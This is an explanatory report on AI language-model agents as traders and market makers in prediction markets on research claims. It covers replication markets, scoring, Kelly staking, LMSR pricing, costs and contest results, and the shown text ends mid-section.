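# AI forecasting agents as traders and market makers on research claims

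## Research-claim markets and the case for AI traders

A research-claim market is a prediction market where traders buy and sell contracts on research claims, which are specific statements of a finding that a later test can support or contradict. Each contract pays according to whether its claim passes a stated test, usually a replication, in which researchers test the same question with new data. The economist Robin Hanson first suggested markets on scientific questions in "Could gambling save science?". Almenberg and co-authors later tried the idea in the laboratory, according to the history in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a paper on a US defence research programme. Since 2012, researchers have run such markets on several large replication projects in psychology and economics.

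The traders in research-claim markets have mostly been academics, in groups of a few dozen, betting with money the organisers gave them. An AI trader is a program that estimates a probability for a claim and trades on it. The main reason to use one is that researchers publish far more claims than any group of paid experts can price, and AI tools are increasing the number.

### One contract, from purchase to settlement

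A typical claim in a replication market is that people give more to charity when a picture of eyes hangs above the collection box. A team publishes its design for a replication, and the organisers open a market before anyone knows the result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the data from four projects that worked this way. Traders received tokens to spend on contracts, each of which paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it did not. At the end, the organisers exchanged tokens for money.

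Suppose the charity contract costs 0.60 tokens. A trader who puts the chance of replication at 0.75 would gain 0.40 tokens if the study replicates and lose 0.60 if it doesn't. She expects a profit of 0.75 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 tokens per contract, so she buys. Her buying pushes the price up, and at 0.75 her expected profit is zero. Someone who puts the chance at 0.50 would sell instead. The price settles where nobody with tokens left expects to profit by moving it, so it can be read as the group's probability. This reading is approximate because a cautious trader stops well before the price reaches her own estimate, and a trader who has run out of tokens can't influence it further. Traders don't need to find a partner for each trade, because the four projects used an automated market maker that is always available to buy and sell at prices set by a formula, the logarithmic market scoring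 rule (LMSR).

Settlement, the decision on the contract's outcome, needs an unambiguous rule. Three of the four projects counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction at the 5% level. The fourth, Many Labs 2, had very large samples and required a p-value below 0.0001. The contract therefore pays on the result of a single replication, which Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, call "only a proxy for truth". Gordon and colleagues suspect that some failures in the two earliest projects were false negatives. Those teams chose sample sizes to detect effects as large as those originally published, and published effects tend to be inflated.

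### Scoring the forecasts

The standard measure of a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for a claim that held and 0 for a claim that failed. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives three claims probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first replicates, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, for a score of about 0.16. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Overconfidence can raise the score sharply, since a forecast of 0.9 on a claim that fails adds 0.81 to the sum of squared gaps.

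A forecaster can earn a bad Brier score through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the claims given a probability of 0.2 should replicate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that hold than to claims that fail. A forecaster can easily have one without the other. If half of all claims replicate, a forecaster who says 0.5 every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the forecasts do not help anyone decide which papers to trust.

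Human markets have roughly the opposite profile. In Gordon and colleagues' pool, the average final price was 0.63 but only 49% of the findings replicated, so the traders were too optimistic, though they could still tell good claims from bad. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments, then replicated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two others drawn at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, against 33% of the bottom 12. Excess optimism is a better fault than poor sorting, because anyone with a record of past outcomes can adjust optimistic prices downward, but that adjustment won't sort claims that the traders failed to sort.

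### How good the human traders are

Liu and colleagues report that market prices predicted 73% of 104 replications correctly, counting a price above 0.50 as a prediction that the finding would replicate and a price below 0.50 as a prediction that it would not. Gordon and colleagues, whose pooled dataset omits one finding that lacked survey forecasts, report 75 of 103, which is also 73%. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, whereas 25 of those priced higher failed, so a low price was a much more reliable signal than a high one. Averaging the probabilities that the same people had given in an earlier survey did nearly as well, at 66%. That difference could easily be chance, although the market's average error was clearly smaller.

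In the same pooled data, a simple rule based on p-values was right as often as the market. Of the original results with a p-value under 0.005, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who bet on every claim in the first group and against every claim in the second would have been right about 73% of the time without reading a paper. The market prices were more informative than that rule (their correlation with outcomes was 0.58, against 0.46 for the p-value split), but the market's advantage over the rule is smaller than its 73% accuracy alone suggests.

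The newest human market did worse. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on classic studies in social psychology and decision making. The prices correctly predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes (64%). Since 16 of the studies replicated, always predicting replication would have been right 57% of the time. The market's Brier score was 0.22. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs a forecasting contest for automated systems, wants those systems to score consistently below 0.20 before it regards them as a workable answer to the shortage of research evaluation. The human market missed that target, though the two numbers are only loosely comparable because the claims differ.

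The largest trial was SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and markets; another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and combined their judgements. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (April 2026), the two methods reached 76% and 78% on their best-performing metrics. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and 33 co-authors, gives medians of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68 to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59 to 78%). They could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so each claim counts for 2.7 percentage points, and a difference of one claim accounts for the gap between 76% and 78%.

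The human standard is therefore roughly 65 to 75% of claims forecast on the right side of 0.50. That is accurate enough to help decide what to replicate first, but it does not replace replication, as Chandrashekar and colleagues also conclude.

### Why more human traders will not close the gap

Good human forecasts take many people a lot of time. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave each trader $50 and ran each round of trading for two weeks. In the first round, 136 people signed up and 64 traded. Holzmeister and colleagues also gave each trader $50, for a total of about $8,100 for 41 claims, or nearly $200 per claim before anyone ran a replication.

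Replication Markets tried to cover more claims. Its recruitment notice, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), promised more than $100,000 in total to the most accurate of some 500 expected forecasters, and the project's share of the work was 3,000 claims. Its surveys paid $80, $40, $20 and $20 to the four best forecasters on each batch of ten claims, or $16 a claim (*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*). Each claim cost less to assess but also received less attention.

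| Market | Claims | Trades | Trades per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pooled projects (Gordon and colleagues) | 103 | 7,850 | 76 |
| Online experiments (Holzmeister and colleagues) | 41 | 4,412 | 108 |
| Classic studies (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 28 | about 2,200 | 80 |
| Replication Markets, first round (Liu and colleagues) | 300 | 1,729 | 6 |

With six trades on a contract, the price may reflect little more than which traders happened to log in. Such a market lacks liquidity, the capacity to absorb trades without a large move in the price. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes a commercial exchange that offered contracts on the global temperature of 2012, split into bands of 0.05°C. Some of these contracts traded too little to yield reliable probabilities. Replication Markets still reached a median accuracy of 73% despite thin trading, but this is weak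 reassurance because it covers only 37 claims.

Liu and colleagues note that traders must also wait a year for replication outcomes, and that most claims never get one, because teams could replicate only a small fraction of SCORE's claims. The programme began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026, with replication attempts on 164 of the 3,900 papers it had sampled. Traders who guess which claims the organisers will test have good reason to ignore the rest. Liu and colleagues' remedy is a decision market, in which every claim has some known chance *p* of selection and the organisers multiply the payoff on a selected claim by 1/*p*. At a 5% chance, they multiply the payoff on a winning contract by 20. The expected payoff is then the same as if every claim went to replication, since *p* × 1/*p* = 1, so honest effort is worthwhile on all of them. However, traders' actual earnings depend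 more on luck, because a person who trades on 40 claims at that 5% chance gets paid on only about two.

Meanwhile, the Center for Open Science estimates that researchers produced more than 10 million publications in 2024, compared with slightly fewer than 4 million in 2000, and that the supply of reviewers has not kept up. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, names AI tools as one of the causes. arXiv tightened its limits on submitters on 1 October. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

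At $200 a claim, pricing a single claim from each of October's papers would take about $8.4 million. At the $16 of the SCORE surveys it would take under $700,000, which is not an absurd sum for a month of the world's preprints. The people are harder to find. At 80 trades a claim, the same month would need more than three million trades from readers who understand the papers. (Many arXiv papers also contain mathematics or theory that no replication could test, so a market there would need other kinds of settlement.)

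### The proposal to let machines trade

The idea of machines betting against each other began as a machine-learning method, before the language models that now make it attractive. *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) describes a market in which each trained classifier is a trader with a budget. For every training example, the classifiers stake part of their budgets on the possible answers. The algorithm finds the price at which total winnings equal total stakes whichever answer is right, then pays out on the true one.

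In the simplest version, each classifier stakes a fixed fraction η of its budget and splits the stake according to its own probabilities. The price is then the budget-weighted average of those probabilities,

$$c = \frac{\sum_m \beta_m h_m}{\sum_m \beta_m},$$

where β is a classifier's budget and *h* its probability for the answer in question. Say two classifiers each hold a budget of 1 and stake a tenth of it, and they give a claim 0.8 and 0.4. The price is 0.6. If the claim holds, the first has 0.08 on the right answer, collects 0.08 / 0.6 = 0.133, and ends with 1.033; the second ends with 0.967. On the next claim the first counts for slightly more. Over many examples money flows to the accurate classifiers, and Barbu and Lay prove that the whole procedure is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard way of fitting a statistical model to data. In a test on finding lymph nodes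 in CT scans, the market raised the detection rate of an established method from 79.6% to 81.2% at the same rate of false alarms. *The Artificial Regression Market* (2012) extended the approach from yes-or-no questions to numerical ones, which in a research-claim market could mean the size of an effect.

All this learning depends on known answers. The replication projects have supplied a few hundred in more than a decade, whereas a medical image set can supply thousands.

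In 2020, Liu and colleagues proposed applying the market idea to AI research, with people as the traders. Each claim in a machine-learning paper would have its own market on whether others could reproduce it. They noted that one conference, AAAI 2020, had received more than 8,800 submissions. They also planned to release the project's data for training AI models to rate claims.

*A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which bots replace human traders and trade on measurable properties of a paper, such as its p-values and sample size. In Penn State's *Scientists tap AI betting agents to help solve research reproducibility concerns*, Sarah Rajtmajer explained that researchers with cash to bet are good at predicting replication, but human markets are "expensive and slow". The bots were right on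 89% of the papers they scored. They scored only 68 of 192, because they did not trade on papers unlike any they had seen in training. Random guesses on the other 124 would have brought overall accuracy to about 64%. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that SCORE's machine systems, when tested, failed to distinguish claims that replicate from claims that do not.

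The general economic argument for AI traders comes from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In November 2024 he wrote about "info finance", the practice of starting from a fact one wants to know and designing a market to elicit it. In the passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he argued that the most interesting uses are "millions of mini-markets" on small questions. Such markets usually fail because no skilled trader will do a careful analysis for a few hundred dollars of profit, and there are too few naive traders to win money from. If AI does the analysis for almost nothing, these obstacles matter less, and one could get "reasonably high-quality info elicited even on markets with $10 of volume". Somebody may still have to subsidise the trading, but the subsidy per question becomes small.

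The full essay, Vitalik Buterin's *From prediction markets to info finance*, lists scientific peer review among the uses. Markets could identify results that need rechecking and help readers judge how far to trust the others in the meantime. The essay also borrows an idea from Hanson that suits replication well. When a trusted judgement is slow and costly, a market predicts its outcome every time, but the judgement itself is made only rarely, perhaps in one case in ten thousand. Those odds would put off human traders, since someone who prices 40 claims would almost certainly never see one settle, while a program that prices a million would see about a hundred.

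Cheaper trading, however, does not improve the traders' judgement. Replications would remain slow and scarce, so AI traders would mostly price claims that nobody will ever check, and it matters a great deal whether they are at least as accurate as the human crowds and the p-value rule. A market also needs traders who bring different information. Forty copies of one language model may all read the literature the same way, as forty academics would not, and the extra copies would then add liquidity but no information. Buterin expected many markets to mix people and AI, but it is unclear what the people would contribute and whether their contribution would survive among much faster traders. The growing number of papers on arXiv is also partly the work of AI. If the same few models write the claims and set the prices, or if developers train research systems to earn high prices, errors in the claims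 and errors in the prices may no longer be independent.

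## How a language model trades and makes a market

The contract on the claim about the picture of eyes above the charity collection box is still priced at 0.60. To trade it, a language model has to turn the original paper into a probability and the probability into an order. The best-documented such systems trade on politics, weather and sport, but the steps would be the same for a research claim.

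### From a paper to a probability

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so a surrounding program has to put everything the model needs into each prompt. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes such a program. The model receives a question and has at most ten steps to answer it. At each step it can search the web, open a page, query a data source or submit a forecast, and it rewrites a short record of its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. For the charity claim, the model would read the paper, note the p-value and the sample size, and search for earlier attempts to find the same effect. If it found a failed attempt with a large sample, it would lower its probability and might then check whether that team had used the same kind of picture.

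Two runs of one model on the same question can produce very different forecasts, because different early searches turn up different evidence. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs started at 0.50 and spread out to a standard deviation of 0.20. His system averages five runs by default. If these give the charity claim 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.77, the forecast is 0.70. Averaging reduces the variation caused by different searches, but it can't correct a mistake that all five runs make.

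The developer also has to decide whether to show the model the market price. Murphy does, and this substantially improves its forecasts on market questions. But on those questions the finished system beat the market price alone by only 2.3 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, a margin that could be due to chance. Copying the price produces good forecasts but no trading profit, because a trader profits only when its estimate differs from the price and is right. It is probably safer for a trader to make a first estimate without seeing the price, and then consider what the other traders might know.

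### From a probability to a bet

Good forecasts do not guarantee profitable trades. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news and prices for 1,367 events on Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, about level with the market's 0.187. Yet betting $1 on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts returned only $0.943 on average.

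At 0.60, the charity contract looks cheap to a trader who believes 0.70. Each token staked has an expected return of 0.70/0.60 − 1, or about 17%. A trader that simply maximised expected profit would stake everything it had, and the first failed claim would bankrupt it. The Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth instead. If the price is *q* and the trader's probability is *p*, the fraction of wealth to stake is

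$$f = \frac{p - q}{1 - q}.$$

For the charity claim, the Kelly bet is 0.10/0.40, or a quarter of the trader's wealth. The bet multiplies the trader's wealth by *p*/*q* if the claim holds and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it fails. A Kelly trader therefore grows richer in the long run only if its probabilities have a better logarithmic score than the prices.

The formula assumes that *p* is correct, so an overconfident model bets too much. Suppose the true chance is 0.70 but the model estimates 0.90. The table shows the results for a trader that starts with 100 tokens and makes the same kind of bet on ten claims in succession, each at a price of 0.60.

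| Trader's probability and rule | First stake | After one success | After one failure | After seven successes and three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, full Kelly | 25 | 117 | 75 | 124 |
| 0.90, full Kelly | 75 | 150 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.90, a quarter of Kelly | 19 | 113 | 81 | 122 |

The overconfident trader loses nearly three-quarters of its money even though it picks the right side and each bet has a positive expected profit. Cutting the stake to a quarter of the Kelly amount almost eliminates the loss.

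*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses quarter-Kelly stakes for this reason. The paper replays an archive of bets that its trading program had considered on Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. Flat stakes of $10 on 58 bets lost 10.7% of the money. Stakes in proportion to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%, because the widest gaps included confident mistakes. With quarter-Kelly stakes, and with filters that rejected 16 of the bets, the program gained 15.9%. That gain is weak evidence of skill, because it rests on 42 trades, not all of them settled, and the underlying forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than forecasting 0.50 every time. The losses are more informative, since they suggest that a model is often wrong when it disagrees sharply with a market.

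Language models can be extremely overconfident when they trade. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which small language models traded on general-knowledge questions. Each model staked a share of its wealth equal to its stated confidence minus the price. The models stated confidences of 0.9 to 1.0, but a single model working alone was right about 70% of the time. At a price of 0.70, a model with 70% accuracy and a stated confidence of 0.95 would stake a quarter of its wealth on a bet with no expected profit.

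Slow settlement gives a trader with a choice of markets another reason to avoid replication contracts. Wang and colleagues rank possible trades by expected return per month, since a stake is locked up until settlement. The 17% return on the charity contract comes to about 1.4% a month if the replication takes a year. The same return on a contract that settles next week works out to about 71% a month by their formula, so a program that ranks trades this way would almost never buy the charity contract. The human projects avoided this by giving traders tokens they could spend only on replication contracts, and the sponsor of an AI market would probably need to do the same.

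### Buying from a formula

The order now needs a counterparty. In the replication markets this was the LMSR, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes as a combination of a scoring rule and a betting market. The market maker keeps a count *q*ᵢ of the contracts outstanding on each outcome. It applies the cost function

$$C(\mathbf{q}) = b \ln \sum_i e^{q_i/b},$$

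and a trader whose order changes the counts from **q** to **q′** pays C(**q′**) − C(**q**). The price of outcome *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the liquidity. Begin and colleagues used *b* = 100.

A new market with *b* = 100, two outcomes and no contracts sold has a price of 0.50. To raise the price to 0.70, and so the odds to 0.70/0.30, a trader has to buy 100 × ln(0.70/0.30) = 84.7 contracts. This raises the cost function from 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 to 120.4, so the trader pays the difference of 51.1, or about 0.60 per contract. The trader collects 84.7 if the claim holds, for a profit of 33.6, and loses the 51.1 if it fails. If the true probability is 0.70, the expected profit is 0.70 × 84.7 − 51.1 = 8.2.

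A trader who believes the probability is 0.70 can expect to make at most this much, because the next contract would cost more than 0.70. A Kelly trader with a total of 100 tokens would stop earlier, at about 0.60, and the price would move closer to 0.70 only when others with similar beliefs traded.

A trader can also lose money through overconfidence. If the true probability is 0.70 but the trader believes 0.90 and pushes the price there, it pays 160.9 for 219.7 contracts, with an expected loss of 7.1. A better-informed trader can then push the price back down to 0.70, with an expected profit of 15.4. Together the two still have an expected profit of 8.2. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the general result that the maker's revenue depends only on where the market opens and closes. The mistaken trader therefore covers the added expense of the correction, and the sponsor pays nothing extra.

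The first trader then has to decide how to interpret the sale. A model that sees the price fall from 0.90 to 0.70 might conclude that the seller knows of a failed replication and lower its own estimate, or it might decide that the seller is wrong and buy again. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran thousands of small markets in which language models traded through an LMSR. Before each turn, his program writes a new prompt with the rules, the trader's private information, its portfolio and the history of trades. The program also calculates how far orders of various sizes would move the price, so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

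The sponsor's loss pays the traders for their information and is largest when the price moves all the way to the right answer. From an opening price of 0.50, the maximum loss is *b* ln 2, or 69.3 in the example, however many people trade. The sponsor can reduce its typical loss by opening each market at a sensible estimate. For an original result with a p-value under 0.005, that might be 0.74, the replication rate for such results in Gordon and colleagues' data. Traders then earn money only for improving on the p-value rule. But the sponsor can lose more in the worst case, up to 134.7 if the claim fails and the traders predicted it.

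It is hard to choose a good value for *b*. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) notes that when *b* is too small, tiny trades move the price a lot, and when it is too large, the price hardly moves and the sponsor has to provide a large subsidy. A different formula cannot remove this tradeoff, because *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a fixed worst-case loss, no market maker can offer more liquidity than another at every price.

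### Quoting is a different job from trading

AI could take part in a research-claim market as a trader or as a quoting agent. An AI trader buys or sells when its estimate differs from the market price. A quoting agent posts a price at which it will buy and a higher price at which it will sell, and tries to earn the difference, called the spread, from traders on both sides. The LMSR also stands ready to buy and sell, but it uses a formula to adjust its price after each order and doesn't assess the claim. In Galanis's experiment, the LMSR provided all the liquidity and language models did all the trading.

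*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its prompt offered "market-making" as a strategy, but used the term for a kind of trading, betting on price movements and getting out before settlement. The models could place only orders for immediate execution, so they could not post quotes, and their trades used up liquidity that others had supplied.

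A quoting agent might offer to buy the charity contract at 0.57 and sell it at 0.63. If one uninformed trader sells to it and another buys from it, the agent makes 0.06 and has no position left. But if the next buyer works in the replicating laboratory and has seen data showing that the contract will pay 1, the agent loses 0.37 by selling it at 0.63. This is an example of adverse selection, in which the people most eager to trade at a quoted price tend to be those who know it is wrong.

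The standard model of the problem comes from the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of holding, a fraction *a* of the agent's customers already know the result, and the rest buy or sell at random. To break even, the agent must sell at the probability that the claim holds *given that somebody wants to buy*, which is (1 + *a*)/2, and buy at the probability given that somebody wants to sell, which is (1 − *a*)/2. The spread between the two prices is therefore *a*. With one informed customer in ten, the quotes are 0.45 and 0.55; with one in two, they are 0.25 and 0.75. If every customer is informed, the quotes are 0 and 1, and trade stops. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) points out that the spread in this model remains positive even if processing orders and holding contracts cost nothing, so cheaper computing would not remove it.

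A market on replications has few of the casual bettors whose losses, in sports markets, can cover the agent's losses to insiders. The agent can widen its quotes until hardly anyone trades, accept a subsidy, or withdraw. *Robust Market Making* (2025) used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train market makers in simulated markets. Those that could refuse to quote managed their risk better than those that had to quote all the time. But refusing is bad for the sponsor, who needs a price on every claim. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes continuous quoting as impractical for obscure or short-lived events, and a subsidised formula looks like the better default for research claims.

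Spreads can be narrow even when there is adverse selection. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) models a market in which one market maker knows more than its competitors, and customers' orders do not depend on how much it knows. As that maker's information improves, the others' spreads do not widen, but the information changes who profits and who bears the losses. A sponsor who hired several AI agents to quote could therefore see narrow spreads while the best-informed agent took money from the rest.

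### What a month of claims would cost

Cost estimates for AI markets should separate the subsidy from the cost of running the models. The table uses October's 42,152 arXiv submissions, with one claim from each. It assumes that contracts pay $1 and that markets open at 0.50 and typically close at well-calibrated prices of 0.70 or 0.30. It also assumes that a forecast takes five runs of ten calls, the maximum in Murphy's usual set-up, and that each call costs $0.02 (about 20,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at an assumed $1 per million).

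| Item | Assumption | Per claim | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, worst case | *b* = $100; every price reaches the right answer | $69.30 | $2.9 million |
| Subsidy, expected | *b* = $100; typical closing prices | $8.20 | $347,000 |
| Subsidy, expected | *b* = $10; typical closing prices | $0.82 | $35,000 |
| Model use, light | One trader, one forecast | $1 | $42,000 |
| Model use, heavy | Ten traders, three forecasts each | $30 | $1.3 million |

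A sponsor with *b* = $100 and one light trader would expect to spend about $9 a claim, compared with nearly $200 for Holzmeister and colleagues' human market. Using ten traders that revise their forecasts twice raises the total to about $38, more than double the $16 for the SCORE surveys. AI trading can therefore cost more than human forecasting, but it doesn't require recruiting thousands of experts. These figures exclude the cost of the replications, which is far higher.

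The subsidy also has to be large enough to make forecasting worthwhile. With *b* = $10, the first trader can expect to make $0.82 from a forecast that costs $1 to produce, so an independent operator would have no reason to trade. With *b* = $100, the first trader can expect $8.20, but a second trader with the same forecast would earn nothing because the price would already be at 0.70. Ten independent traders would spend $10 on model use to compete for that $8.20. A sponsor could instead run all the traders. The subsidy would then move between its own accounts, and its only real cost would be model use, but the sponsor would have to show that the market did better than a plain average of the same forecasts.

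These subsidy amounts also apply only if every contract settles. If only one claim in a hundred goes to replication and the sponsor refunds trades on the rest, the subsidy and the traders' reward fall a hundredfold. Multiplying the payoffs on the selected claims by 100, as in Liu and colleagues' decision market, restores both.

### Liquidity without information

An LMSR market stays at 0.50, or wherever the sponsor opened it, if no informed trader visits. Raising *b* does not help by itself. At *b* = 100, a trader with 51.1 tokens can move the price from 0.50 to 0.70. At *b* = 1,000, the same sum moves it only to about 0.525. A higher *b* pays traders more for their information, but they also need more money to move the price enough to reflect it.

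In human markets, a few traders seem to contribute most of the useful information. Bossaerts and co-authors, whose 2024 study Galanis summarises, identified informed traders from their behaviour in prediction markets run with the LMSR. These traders were a small minority, and markets that included some of them forecast better than markets that did not. Adding a hundred bots with no new information would increase trading without adding the informed traders associated with better forecasts.

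*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which all the trading at first came from "noise traders", programs that bought and sold at random. As language models replaced them, the price tracked the asset's fair value more closely. The models could see the gap between the price and the fair value and only had to trade in the right direction, but nobody knows the fair value in a research-claim market.

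Fast automated trading may discourage research. Galanis cites stock market studies in which algorithmic trading improved liquidity and made prices react faster to news, but also a 2018 study by Weller, who found that it can reduce how much information traders gather. The same could happen with replications. If someone spends a week reanalysing a paper's data and bots copy her first trade within seconds, she has little reason to do another reanalysis.

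### AI traders on real exchanges in 2026

AI agents can now reach real prediction markets in several ways. Galanis reports that the US broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public launched agents in September that can trade on Kalshi. The user describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the rules run as ordinary code once the user approves them. Kalshi provides the contracts and handles the trades. Public's AI mostly translates the user's instructions into orders. Unlike Murphy's program, it doesn't weigh new evidence before each trade, so the product may add trading volume without adding new forecasts.

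Nobody seems to have measured how much of the trading comes from language models. Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (2026), but this total does not separate AI from other traders. Studies of Polymarket accounts come a little closer by identifying bots. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 accounts that had bet on long shots and classified 760 of them, about 6%, as bots. A bot here is any automated account, and most may not use a language model.

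*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that the top 1% of accounts that post quotes supplied 84.1% of the volume on that side of the market. Individual markets usually have more competition among market makers than this suggests. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found that the median of 600 Polymarket markets was about as competitive as one with 32 equal-sized market makers, though one to three accounts dominated some thin or niche markets. Contracts on replications would be very thin, so a single quoting agent could set the price alone.

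The clearest evidence on profits is Zhang and colleagues' trial. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, six language models from five companies each traded $10,000 of real money on Kalshi, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. On Polymarket, where the models could choose any market, they lost an average of 1.1% over a shorter period. Bad forecasts were the main cause of the Kalshi losses. The best model won 52% of the positions it held to settlement, and the worst won 15%. The amount of research a model did had no clear relation to its results.

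Trading costs reduced the models' returns further. Spreads on these exchanges are often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents might get only 48 cents when it sold. The models closed more than half of their positions before settlement. Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past Kalshi trading with realistic fees in *PredictionMarketBench* and also found that a program could lose money just by trading too much.

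These losses are a poor guide to how a current model would do on research claims, because more capable models have since replaced the six, and 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions concerned the weather. Profits are also easier to find in neglected markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested statistical election models against Kalshi's prices. None would have made money on the presidential contests, which attracted more than $200 million. The only model that clearly beat Kalshi's prices did so on races for the House of Representatives, where the contracts were six days old and little money had changed hands. Replication contracts would resemble the House races much more than the presidential ones, though a trader can't make much money in a market with so few traders.

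Evidence on spreads is missing. Economists have measured how older trading algorithms affect liquidity in stock markets, but there seems to be no comparable study of language models on prediction markets. There also seems to be no published test in which a language model posts buy and sell quotes on a real prediction market and bears the losses. Zhang and colleagues plan to let their models place orders that wait for a buyer or seller, which would make such a test possible. The mathematical theory is also recent. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) claims to be the first to treat the choice of quotes on such markets as a problem in stochastic control, the mathematics of steering a system subject to chance.

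## How accurately AI forecasts research results

The main evidence on how well AI forecasts research claims comes from the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public contest in which teams submitted probabilities but did not trade. The Center for Open Science ran three rounds between 2025 and 2026. The forecasts were useless in the first round, fairly good in the second, and somewhat worse in the third.

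### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams could use language models, older machine-learning methods or any other automated method. They received hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects as training data, then a list of new claims, with an effect size and a p-value where available. One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). In the first two rounds, the answers came from SCORE replications that were still unpublished when the teams submitted, so no system could look them up.

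| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Claims that replicated | Replication rate, top-rated v. bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 52% | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 55% | 78% v. 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 46% | 61% v. 29% |

In round 1, every team beat random numbers, which would score about 0.33 on average, but no team beat a constant forecast of 0.5. Results were much better in round 2, where the gap between the top and bottom fifths was close to the 50-point gap in Holzmeister and colleagues' human market.

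The table slightly overstates the teams' accuracy because the organisers counted each team's best-scoring model in every round, and a team could submit up to three sets of forecasts in round 1. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports that "nearly all" the models beat 0.25 in round 2.

The paper also reports the median ROC-AUC, which measures only discrimination. ROC-AUC is the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen claim that replicated a higher score than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The median rose from 0.53 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 2, so a typical model in round 2 ordered about two in three such pairs correctly. Because ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, adding 0.1 to all of a model's forecasts would change its Brier score but not its ROC-AUC.

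Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, slightly below the human forecasters' 65 to 75%. The paper reports that the best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

The organisers' target of 0.20 is a 20% improvement on the constant forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses only two probabilities, *p* and 1 − *p*, has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). Such a forecaster would score 0.233 if right 63% of the time, and would have to be right 72% of the time to reach 0.20. Meeting the target therefore requires roughly the accuracy of a good human market, with better calibration than those markets have usually had.

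### Why round 3 went worse

The Center for Open Science analysed the round 3 results by splitting the Brier score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + r(1-r),$$

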